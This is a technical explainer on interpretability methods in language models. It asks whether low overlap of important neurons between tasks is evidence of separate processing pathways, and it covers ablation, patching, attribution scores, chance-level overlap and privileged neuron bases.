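# Neuron overlap and shared subspaces as evidence for separate processing pathways in neural networks

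## Neurons, directions and subspaces in a language model

Neuron overlap is the share of a neural network's most important neurons that two tasks have in common. If two tasks depend on different neurons, does the network process them separately?

Researchers often treat low neuron overlap between tasks as evidence of separate processing pathways. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the 0.1% of neurons most important to each of 46 tasks in six large language models. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. These sets of neurons overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The researchers concluded that language models develop a modular organisation like that of the human brain, which, for instance, handles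 language and reasoning about other minds in separate networks. Whether this follows depends on what a neuron is and how else a network can keep two tasks apart.

### One transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token separately. Blocks pass information to later blocks through the residual stream, which holds a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token. The vector starts as a representation of the token alone, and every block adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared the stream to a communication channel because the stream does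 no processing itself.

So a layer amounts to two additions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give them in roughly this form, leaving out a step that rescales the vector:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Neurons, in the sense that matters for neuron overlap, live inside the MLP block. The block first compares the stream with a set of input weights, one vector $r_i$ for each neuron $i$, by taking a dot product: it multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It then passes each of these numbers through a nonlinear function $\sigma$. A simple choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The function is elementwise,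 meaning that it acts on each number without regard to the others. Finally the block multiplies each result by that neuron's output weights, a vector $w_i$ as long as the stream, and adds everything up:

$$a_i = \sigma(r_i \cdot x_{\text{mid}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}) = \sum_i a_i\, w_i$$

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same decomposition, with $r_i$ called the "key" and $w_i$ the "value". A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer, and its activation is the number $a_i$, taken after the nonlinearity and before the output weights. The block's output is a different vector with different coordinates. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the hidden-layer activations "MLP activations" and the block's outputs "MLP outputs".

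A neuron therefore has an index $i$ in the hidden layer, and a read direction $r_i$ and a write direction $w_i$ in the residual stream. The index is only a label, since renumbering the neurons in a block, along with their weights, would not change the model's behavior. The read and write directions connect the neuron to the rest of the model. If neurons 12 and 4,071 of one block write along the same direction, a later layer receives only the sum of their outputs, which does not determine which neuron was active. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so its write directions cannot all be at right angles to one another and some overlap is unavoidable.

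Many recent models use gated neurons. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes these as having two read directions and one write direction. The activation is $\text{Swish}(r_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (r_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$, where Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU and $x$ is the rescaled stream. Since this product can be negative, a gated neuron can either add its write vector to the stream or subtract it.

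Gerstner and Schütze also measured the cosine between $r_{\text{in}}$ and the write direction in 12 models. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The median was positive in the early-middle layers, where many neurons strengthen the direction they detect, and negative towards the end, where more of them weaken it. Many neurons write along a direction unrelated to anything they read, so knowing which inputs activate a neuron is not enough to determine what it writes.

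### Directions, subspaces and projection

If a hidden layer has three neurons and their activations on some token are 2, 1 and 3, its activation vector is $h = (2, 1, 3)$. This vector is a point in a three-dimensional activation space in which each neuron is one axis.

A direction is a vector of length 1 in this space. For example, $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ is a direction because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. The activity along $u$ is the dot product $u \cdot h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, a weighted sum of the first two neurons' activations. A single neuron corresponds to a direction with all the weight on one coordinate. For the third neuron, this direction is $v = (0, 0, 1)$, and the activity along it is the neuron's activation, 3.

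A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by scaling and adding a few directions. The combinations of $u$ and $v$ form a plane. Because $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles, with a dot product of zero), they are an orthonormal basis of that plane. Projecting $h$ onto the plane means finding the point in the plane closest to $h$. With an orthonormal basis, that point is the sum of the basis directions, each multiplied by the activity along it.

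$$2u + 3v = (1.2,\ 1.6,\ 3)$$

Subtracting the projection from $h$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$, which is orthogonal to the plane. The squared length of $h$ is 14, of which the projection accounts for 13 and the remainder for 1, so the plane captures nearly all of this activity. For a subspace of any size, the projection is $QQ^\top h$, where the columns of $Q$ are the basis directions.

The same plane has infinitely many orthonormal bases. If we replace $u$ and $v$ with $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$, the activities change from 2 and 3 to about 3.54 and −0.71, but the projection is still $(1.2, 1.6, 3)$ because a subspace does not depend on the directions chosen to describe it. The number of dimensions in a subspace also doesn't determine how many neurons it involves. For example, this plane has two dimensions but involves all three neurons.

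A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether the text is in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) models each feature as a direction, so the activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

In superposition, a model represents more features than the space has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a readout of one feature also picks up any overlapping features present on the same input.

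### Ablation and patching

Recording a network's activity shows what the network represents. To find out which of those representations it uses, researchers change the activity and observe the effect on the output.

Ablation replaces the activity of chosen neurons or directions with something uninformative and measures how much worse the model does. Zero is the simplest replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average activation over many inputs slightly more principled, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. A third option is a counterfactual value, the same neuron's activation on an altered version of the prompt.

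Ablating a neuron and ablating a direction are different experiments. In the three-neuron example, setting the first neuron to zero turns $h$ into $(0, 1, 3)$ and reduces the activity along $u$ from 2 to 0.8. Removing the direction $u$ instead means subtracting $2u$, which gives $(0.8, -0.6, 3)$. This leaves no activity along $u$, but both neurons that make up $u$ are still nonzero. A ReLU neuron never produces a negative value like the second neuron's −0.6, which is a reason for some caution in interpreting what the model does next.

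Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations of one component, such as an MLP block, and substitutes them for that block's activations when running the Colosseum prompt. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the block carries information about the landmark. Patching detects only components that respond to differences between the two prompts, so here it misses those that deal only with the language, the grammar or the fact that the prompt asks for a place, which both prompts share.

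The direction of copying also matters. Copying activity from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the original activity was necessary, while copying normal activity into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. A component can pass one test and fail the other. If an output requires both component A and component B, disrupting either breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in an altered run does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, disrupting one alone has no effect, even though both contribute. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads that become active when others fail, and cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Ablation can therefore understate a unit's importance to a task.

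### What "distinct pathways" can mean

A researcher who reports distinct pathways for two tasks may mean that the tasks need different units, that different directions carry their information, or that the network performs different computations for them. People easily confuse these claims, partly because all three sound like "modularity".

Ablating neurons most directly tests the claim about units. When Han and colleagues replaced the top neurons of one task with their counterfactual values, accuracy dropped by 25.9% on average on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. This is good evidence that those neurons matter far more for some tasks than for others, but it only concerns neurons, and choosing a different unit can lead to the opposite conclusion.

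In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared the circuits (the sets of parts responsible for a behaviour) for six tasks in five models. They did this both for whole attention heads and MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model) and for single neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). For whole heads and blocks, with one of their two scoring methods, two tasks' circuits shared 56% of their combined components. Ablating another task's circuit did about as much harm as ablating the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points. For single neurons, a task's own circuit mattered much more than any other task's.

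This is weaker evidence for separate pathways at the finer level than it first appears, because two examples of the same task, such as two addition problems, may also share few neurons. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of just 3.9% of the circuit for any one example. This does not refute Han and colleagues, who found substantial overlap within domains, because the two studies used different models, tasks and ways of pooling examples. But the set of "neurons for addition" may not be clearly defined.

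The claim about directions concerns where information lies in activation space, regardless of which neurons produce it. Elhage and colleagues explain that a transformer might store information in different subspaces of the residual stream because this lets one layer send different information to different later layers. An attention head works with a comparatively small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to the stream without interacting.

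Two processes can use separate directions while sharing neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that syntactic and semantic processing in language models use separate subspaces even though the same units participate in both. Processes can also use different neurons but share a direction, since different neurons can write along a single direction.

Finding information along a direction does not show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the hidden representation to an explanation of the network's computation. Reading a property off the activations supports a claim near the bottom of this scale, while a claim near the top requires an intervention. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* therefore requires a double dissociation, in which either computation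 can be disrupted while the other is spared.

Even a double dissociation does not establish the claim about computations. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the 3,510 transistors of an early processor, a machine that engineers understand completely, as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Among the rest were transistors whose removal stopped only one game. By the standards of a lesion study, these would be Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, and one of each would make a double dissociation. But the transistors are parts of simple general circuits, such as adders, that one game depends on and another does not, so no transistor is specialised for a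 game.

Jonas and Kording relate this to levels of analysis that the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A list of necessary units describes the physical parts. Two separate groups of neurons could follow the same procedure, one for sums written in digits and the other for sums written in words, and their lists would still share no units.

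Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if the processor had performed the same mathematical operation at every step, so that each behaviour isolated one function. Few language-model tasks come close to isolating one function. Even to complete "86 + 15 =", a model has to recognise the digits and the plus sign and work out that a number should come next before it can add.

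## How neuron overlap becomes a claim of separate pathways

A model answering "86 + 15 =" also uses neurons that aren't specific to addition. To isolate the ones that are, researchers usually compare two prompts that differ as little as possible, score each neuron by its contribution to the difference in the answers, and keep the highest scorers. They repeat this for every task, measure how much the resulting lists overlap, and then interfere with the neurons on one list to see which other tasks the model does worse on. Han and colleagues used this procedure in an August 2026 study that makes the strongest current case for separate pathways in language models.

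### Paired prompts and importance scores

Han and colleagues wrote between 204 and 2,664 pairs of prompts for each task. In an arithmetic pair, one number changes, as in "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". In a grammar pair, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are" and "The key on the table" by "is". In a social pair, Ali has just won or lost a competition, and the model has to say how Ali feels. The researchers kept only the pairs on which a model answered both prompts correctly. They dropped a task for any model that got fewer than 60% of the task's pairs right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

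Like patching in general, this comparison misses neurons that respond the same way to both prompts. A neuron that detects that a prompt involves arithmetic scores zero, however much the model relies on it. Different tasks are most likely to share general-purpose neurons like this one, but no task's list includes them. Some of the low overlap between tasks may therefore come from the design of the prompts.

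The direct way to score a neuron is to patch it, but that takes a separate run for each neuron, and the six models have 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons each. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used it to score the connections between a model's components, with two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass. The backward pass computes gradients, meaning how fast the output changes as each activation changes. For neuron $i$, Han and colleagues compute:

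$$\text{score}_i = \left(a_i^{\text{original}} - a_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \times \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on each prompt, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the original prompt's answer minus its raw score for the alternative's answer. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the alternative, and $\mathcal{L}$ rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, the neuron scores 0.4. A high score requires both a difference in activation and a gradient that isn't close to zero. A neuron whose activation differs between "keys" and "key" but has no influence on the verb has a gradient near zero, so it scores near zero.

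The score is an approximation because a gradient is the slope at a single point, while patching moves the activation some distance, and the slope may change along the way. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$ plus a smaller remainder, where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ describes how the output curves. They traced most of the error to nonlinear steps later in the network. The curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the patched neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so you can't tell whether a neuron's score is reliable by inspecting that neuron alone. Han and colleagues used the uncorrected score. Their ablations actually change the activations, so they test whether the chosen neurons matter, but not whether the approximation missed other important neurons.

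For each task, Han and colleagues summed the scores at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, over all the pairs. This leaves out what neurons do on earlier tokens, such as identifying "keys" as a plural when the model processes that word.

### From a ranking to an overlap

Next comes the cutoff. Among neurons with positive scores, which support the right answer, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They compared these top-neuron sets with the Jaccard index, the size of the intersection of two sets divided by the size of their union:

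$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose two tasks have 2,000 top neurons each and share 117 of them. The union contains 3,883 neurons, so the Jaccard index is 3.0%, although the tasks share almost 6% of each list. The reported overlap of 12.9% for tasks in the same domain likewise means that they share about 23% of each list, so even these tasks typically differ in more than three quarters of their top neurons.

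Whether 3.0% is a lot or a little depends on how much two unrelated lists would overlap. Suppose a network has $N$ neurons and each list is a random selection of a fraction $p$ of them. Each of the $pN$ neurons on the first list has a probability $p$ of also being on the second, so the expected intersection is $p^2N$. The union is the sum of the two lists minus the intersection, or $2pN - p^2N$. In a large network the expected Jaccard index is therefore very close to:

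$$\frac{p^2N}{2pN - p^2N} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

At $p = 0.001$, the overlap expected by chance is 0.05%, so the 3.0% overlap between tasks in different domains is about 60 times the chance level. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) also compares overlap with chance. It found a mean Jaccard index of 0.073 between the sets of neurons that help to detect text from different AI generators. Since random sets of those sizes would score about 0.003, it concluded that the sets partly share a substrate even though each is largely specific to its generator.

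The adjustment matters even more with a generous cutoff. At $p = 0.4$, the overlap expected by chance is 25%. In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) describe a system that runs language models on small devices by loading only some of their neurons. They ranked the neurons in each layer by activation size, which does not measure their effect on the output, and took the top 40% for question answering, summarisation and translation. The lists for different tasks overlapped by 24 to 26%, about what chance would give, but they regard this as proof that each task activates its own set of neurons.

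Kabakibo and colleagues do not define "overlap". If they mean the Jaccard index, their result is what random lists would give, so it is not evidence that the tasks use separate neurons. If they mean the share of each list that also appears in the other, chance would give 40%, and the lists overlap less than random ones. But the same paper reports an overlap of 68 to 72% between the top 40% of neurons for these kinds of tasks, as evidence of a common core. Neither definition reconciles the two results. The lower figure may instead count shared neurons as a percentage of all the neurons in a layer. It would then correspond to 60 to 65% of each list, close to the higher figure, and the tasks would share most of their top neurons. Without a definition, the lower figure can't support a claim about specialised neurons.

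### Why uniform chance is too weak a comparison

The formula assumes that every neuron is equally likely to appear on a list, but some neurons are likely to score highly on almost any task. The attribution score multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, so a neuron whose activation swings widely, or one that strongly influences the output in general, tends to score higher on every pair of prompts. A neuron's location also affects its chances of being listed. Han and colleagues found that the top neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers.

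A small pool of such neurons could explain the overlap between domains. If every task's list were a random selection from the same 1.7% of the network, each list would contain about 6% of that pool, and two lists would overlap by 3.0% on average. The lists would then overlap only because they draw on neurons that score highly on every task. An overlap 60 times greater than uniform chance is therefore weak evidence that tasks in different domains share any computation. A stricter comparison would shuffle neurons between lists while keeping fixed how many lists each neuron appears on.

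Han and colleagues used a different null model. They kept the neuron lists fixed and shuffled the domain labels of the 46 tasks 10,000 times. The gap between within-domain and cross-domain overlap was almost never as large with shuffled labels as with the real ones (p < 0.0001). Neurons that score highly on every task can't produce this result, since they raise the overlap of all pairs alike. The test is a good way to check whether tasks in the same domain share more neurons than tasks in different domains, but it does not address whether an overlap of 3.0% is low enough to call two domains separate.

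It would also help to know how much two lists of neurons for the same task overlap, since such lists can differ a good deal. Li and Subramani scored the same tasks in the same models by two methods, and the resulting sets had a Jaccard index of only 0.16. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of hallucination in medical language models, measured neuron activity in two ways, and the resulting lists of 50 to 500 top neurons overlapped by 1 to 8%. Random sets of neurons also detected hallucinations fairly well in that study, scoring 0.76 to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When so many neurons carry similar information, small differences in scoring can change which ones are selected.

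The choice of prompts also matters. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits. The results are not arbitrary, however, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied the analysis of one task in the small model GPT-2, found circuits to be more stable than random ones of the same size, with an instability score of 0.27 against 0.42. The method in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) could measure the ceiling by resampling the prompts repeatedly and averaging the Jaccard index over all pairs of resulting circuits. Han and colleagues do not report such a figure. Summing over hundreds of pairs should make their lists steadier than those from a few prompts, but it remains unclear whether 12.9% is close to the ceiling or far below it.

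### The evidence for four domains

The pattern appears in all six models in Han and colleagues' study, which come from four families and have 24 to 123 billion parameters. Overlap within domains ranges from 11.1% to 14.2%, and overlap across domains from 2.3% to 3.5%. When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the four groups closely matched the four domains. The agreement was 0.78 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance.

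Formal reasoning gets most of the weight in the averages because it has 20 of the 46 tasks, and so 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs. Language has 8 tasks, and physical and social reasoning have 9 each. If each domain counted equally, overlap within domains would be 11.4%, and ablating neurons from a task in the same domain would lower accuracy by about 19 points instead of 25.9. Nine of the formal tasks are also arithmetic, and some differ only in whether the numbers appear as digits or words, so part of the within-domain overlap is between versions of one task. But mathematics and computer code also shared substantially more neurons with each other than mathematics did with physical reasoning, so this doesn't explain all of the overlap.

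The separation depends heavily on the cutoff. The table shows the supplement's overlaps, averaged over the six models, and its accuracy drops for Qwen2.5-32B alone. The chance levels are $p/(2-p)$.

| Neurons kept per task | Chance overlap | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy drop within domains (points) | Accuracy drop across domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
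| 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Overlap within domains is 5.4 times the overlap across domains at the strictest cutoff, but only 1.4 times at the loosest (5%). Han and colleagues point out that some convergence is inevitable because larger sets overlap more by chance. This explains little of the change, since subtracting the chance level at 5% raises the ratio only to 1.5. Longer lists share more neurons across domains even after accounting for chance. Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation is concentrated in the highest-scoring neurons.

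But the lower-ranked neurons still matter. Ablating the top 5% for a task in one domain lowered performance on tasks in other domains by 16.6 points. Li and Subramani saw a similar trend in smaller models. When they selected the top 10% of neurons for each example, ablating a task's own neurons lowered performance by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's. When they selected the top 30%, the difference was 18.1 points. A claim that two tasks use distinct neurons therefore needs to include the cutoff. A strict cutoff can also hide a direction that two tasks share if the direction is spread thinly over many neurons.

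### What the ablations and controls add

Han and colleagues ablated the top neurons for one task while the model ran another, replacing those neurons' activations with their values on the second task's alternative prompts. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Ablating language neurons had the most selective effect, lowering performance by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on everything else. Formal reasoning showed the largest drop within its own domain, 32.0 points, compared with 3.0 elsewhere. For physical reasoning, the drops were 16.0 and 4.1 points. Social reasoning had the weakest result, with drops of 7.9 and 2.0 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

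The size of these drops depends on the replacement values. An activation from the alternative prompt removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, such replacements lowered accuracy within domains by 18.3 points, averaging the four domains equally. Replacing the same neurons' activations with their average values lowered it by only about 4.5 points, and setting them to zero lowered it by about 5.0. Accuracy in other domains fell by less than one point in both cases, so the effect was still selective. But the model kept most of its accuracy without the information in its top neurons for a related task, which suggests that other neurons can perform much of the same function.

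The ablations are also not fully independent of the overlap scores. Judging by its score, a neuron on both tasks' lists should change the second task's answer when it takes its alternative value. More shared neurons should therefore mean a larger drop, and Li and Subramani found that tasks with more overlapping circuits were more sensitive to the ablation of each other's circuits. The experiment confirms that the scores reflect real effects, but it provides much less information about the millions of neurons on neither list.

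Han and colleagues ran the procedure on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to check whether it would produce four groups from any model. GPT-2 small passed 77% of the language pairs but 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones. The last three rates are below the 25% expected from guessing because the model tended to rank the same answer higher for both prompts. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio for GPT-2 small fell to 1.6.

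So the prompts and the scoring method do not create the full pattern by themselves. Han and colleagues conclude that the pattern depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks. That is plausible, but GPT-2 is also roughly 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, which could also affect the pattern. A large model that failed some of the tasks would be a closer comparison.

Tasks in a domain may also share neurons because their prompts have similar meanings. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by four measures of prompt similarity. Sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a sentence) gave the closest match to the four domains, but the agreement was only 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted higher neuron overlap after they controlled for prompt similarity, but the standardised coefficient was only 0.14 with sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to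 0.47 with the cruder measures. Similar meaning therefore seems to explain part of the overlap.

Shared format may also explain some of the overlap among the physical tasks. Seven of the nine use the same template with two worked examples, and changing the template alone can change which circuit a method finds. The control for prompt similarity captures shared wording, but it doesn't compare the same task across templates. Testing the physical tasks in varied formats would show how much of their 12.7% overlap remains.

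All of these analyses count neurons or change their activations. Neither the main text nor the supplement compares the subspaces of activity that the tasks use.

### Low overlap everywhere

An earlier study shows why low overlap between two groups of tasks is not enough to establish separate pathways. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) asked whether models separate formal competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason or recall facts). They chose five tasks of each kind. The formal tasks included subject–verb agreement and making plurals of invented words, and the functional tasks included naming a country's capital and tracking which object is in which box.

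In five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for the circuit behind each task. Their circuits consist mainly of edges, the connections through which one attention head or MLP block influences another. They scored the edges with a refinement of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts' activations, then added the highest-scoring edges until the circuit alone reproduced at least 85% of the model's performance. All the circuits therefore meet the same performance threshold, but their sizes range from 0.71% of a model's edges for subject–verb agreement to 3.00% for a task about coloured objects.

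The median Jaccard index was 0.11 between circuits for a formal task and a functional task, 0.11 between circuits for two functional tasks, and 0.15 between circuits for two formal tasks. Because overlap was also low within each type, the low overlap between types does not by itself show separation. If the models had a distinct system for the form of language, the formal tasks should have shared much more with one another. Hanna and colleagues also grouped the tasks by overlap, and the groups did not follow the division between formal and functional.

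Some of the low values follow from the sizes of the circuits. Even if the smallest circuit lay entirely inside the largest, their Jaccard index would be only $0.71/3.00$, or about 0.24. Nearly all the overlaps were still well above uniform chance, which Hanna and colleagues calculated with the hypergeometric distribution. This gives the probability that two random sets share exactly $k$ members. For circuits with $m$ and $n$ of a model's $N$ edges, it is:

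$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{n}{k}\binom{N-n}{m-k}}{\binom{N}{m}}$$

Hanna and colleagues also found that every circuit contained all of the model's MLP blocks, and that most of the edges common to all circuits connected one MLP block to another. Excluding this shared backbone cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. They conclude that the backbone is the main source of the overlap, but not the only one.

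Hanna and colleagues then compared what the circuits can do. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well one task's circuit performs another task. They ran the model on the second task, kept the first task's circuit intact, and replaced everything outside it with activity from altered prompts. If $m$ is the full model's performance, $m_C$ is the performance with only the circuit intact, and $m_\emptyset$ is the performance with everything replaced, then:

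$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it adds nothing. The median score was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones. Between a formal task and a functional one, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Grouping the tasks by these scores put all five formal tasks together, separate from the functional ones.

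The Jaccard index and cross-task faithfulness can disagree because the Jaccard index counts every edge equally, even though the few edges two circuits share may carry much of the effect. Cross-task faithfulness takes importance into account, so Hanna and colleagues consider it a valid measure of similarity alongside overlap. But a circuit can score well on another task partly because it leaves out edges that work against the right answer. The values within each group are also low in absolute terms. A formal task's circuit typically recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task, compared with at least 85% on its own.

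Hanna and colleagues found similar results for finer units, which they call neurons. These are coordinates of the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks, whereas Han and colleagues' neurons are coordinates of the MLP hidden layer. Overlap was low between almost all tasks, but cross-task faithfulness separated formal from functional tasks more clearly than it had for edges.

The two studies seem to conflict on language. Han and colleagues found an overlap of 9.9% between language tasks and only 1.0% between language and other domains, a much sharper contrast than Hanna and colleagues' 0.15 against 0.11. Han and colleagues used larger, instruction-tuned models and kept a fixed, very small number of neurons. Three of their eight language tasks also test the same rule, agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this hat", "these hats"). Hanna and colleagues' set had only one pair of near-duplicates,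 naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, and that pair had a Jaccard index of 0.43. Running both methods on the same tasks and models would show which of these differences matters.

### What overlap establishes about units

Han and colleagues' results support the claim that, in six large models, the neurons that most influence the choice between two answers differ between domains and are shared more by tasks within a domain. Changing those neurons mostly affects tasks in the same domain, though the evidence is weakest for social reasoning. These results can help predict how altering one ability will affect others.

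Low overlap alone does not show that the domains depend on separate parts of the network. The paired prompts cancel out much of what tasks have in common, and the separation shrinks as the lists grow longer. Hanna and colleagues also found that circuits for two formal tasks had few parts in common, so two circuits can overlap little and still belong to the same system. Low overlap between groups is evidence of separate units only if overlap within groups is clearly higher, as it is in Han and colleagues' data. Even then, the units are single neurons, and ablating them does not show whether the tasks use the same directions in activation space.

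## Whether the neuron axes are special when features are superposed

Infinitely many coordinate systems can describe the same activity, and two tasks that share most of their important coordinates in one system may share few in another. Counting shared neurons therefore makes sense only if the neuron axes are special in some way. One objection to neuron overlap is that the neuron axes are not special when features are in superposition, usually phrased as the neuron basis not being privileged.

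This objection combines two claims. A basis is architecturally privileged if the network treats its axes differently from other directions. Whether features lie along those axes is a separate question that depends on what the network has learned. In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, but such a basis doesn't guarantee that features will line up with neurons.

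### Which axes the architecture singles out

The residual stream has no built-in special axes. Suppose we apply a rotation $R$ to every direction that a block writes to the stream and to every direction that a block reads from it. Each vector $x$ in the stream becomes $Rx$, so all its coordinates change, but a neuron with read direction $r_i$ still receives the same input:

$$(Rr_i)\cdot(Rx) = r_i \cdot x$$

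The rescaling step before each block doesn't interfere with this. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, notes that RMSNorm, a common form of this step, commutes with rotations. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length, and a rotation doesn't change the length. The rotated model therefore computes the same function, but its most important residual-stream coordinates could be completely different.

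The hidden layer of an MLP block doesn't have this freedom. For example, if two ReLU neurons have inputs of 1 and −1, ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we rotate the inputs by 45 degrees first, they become about $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The results differ because ReLU acts on each axis separately, so its output depends on the choice of axes.

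For this reason, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), which describes how to align two separately trained models, allows rotating the residual stream but only reordering the neurons in each MLP block. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, explains that we can rotate the activations after the nonlinearity and undo the rotation in the output weights without changing the block's output. But the input weights can't fully absorb the rotation, so the model would need an extra step to produce the rotated activations.

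The neuron axes are special because of how the block computes its activations, even though later layers receive only the neurons' combined output. Superposition changes neither fact, so the claim that the neuron basis is not privileged under superposition is wrong about the architecture.

### Why the residual stream has some special axes anyway

Trained models do not fully match this account of the residual stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, followed up Tim Dettmers's finding that a few coordinates of the stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any others. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should spread over many coordinates. In the model they studied, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer.

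To detect alignment more generally, they used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis values were far higher, but after a random rotation they were almost exactly 3, so the extreme values lined up with the coordinate axes.

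Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. The heavy tails remained when they used a normalisation step with no preferred axes. Rotating the weights of a trained model barely changed its performance, which made rounding errors an unlikely explanation. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks performed as well as the original, but their streams no longer had special axes. The researchers provisionally attributed the special axes to Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights during training. Adam scales each weight's update using the history of that weight's own gradient, so it depends on the coordinate system in which the weights are stored.

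Later experiments support this explanation. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 with different optimizers. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which also keeps a history for each weight. It was about 3 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not scale each weight separately. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus found the same contrast in a much smaller model. The SGD model needed about 16 times as many steps as the Adam model to reach the same performance, but its kurtosis stayed near the normal value throughout.

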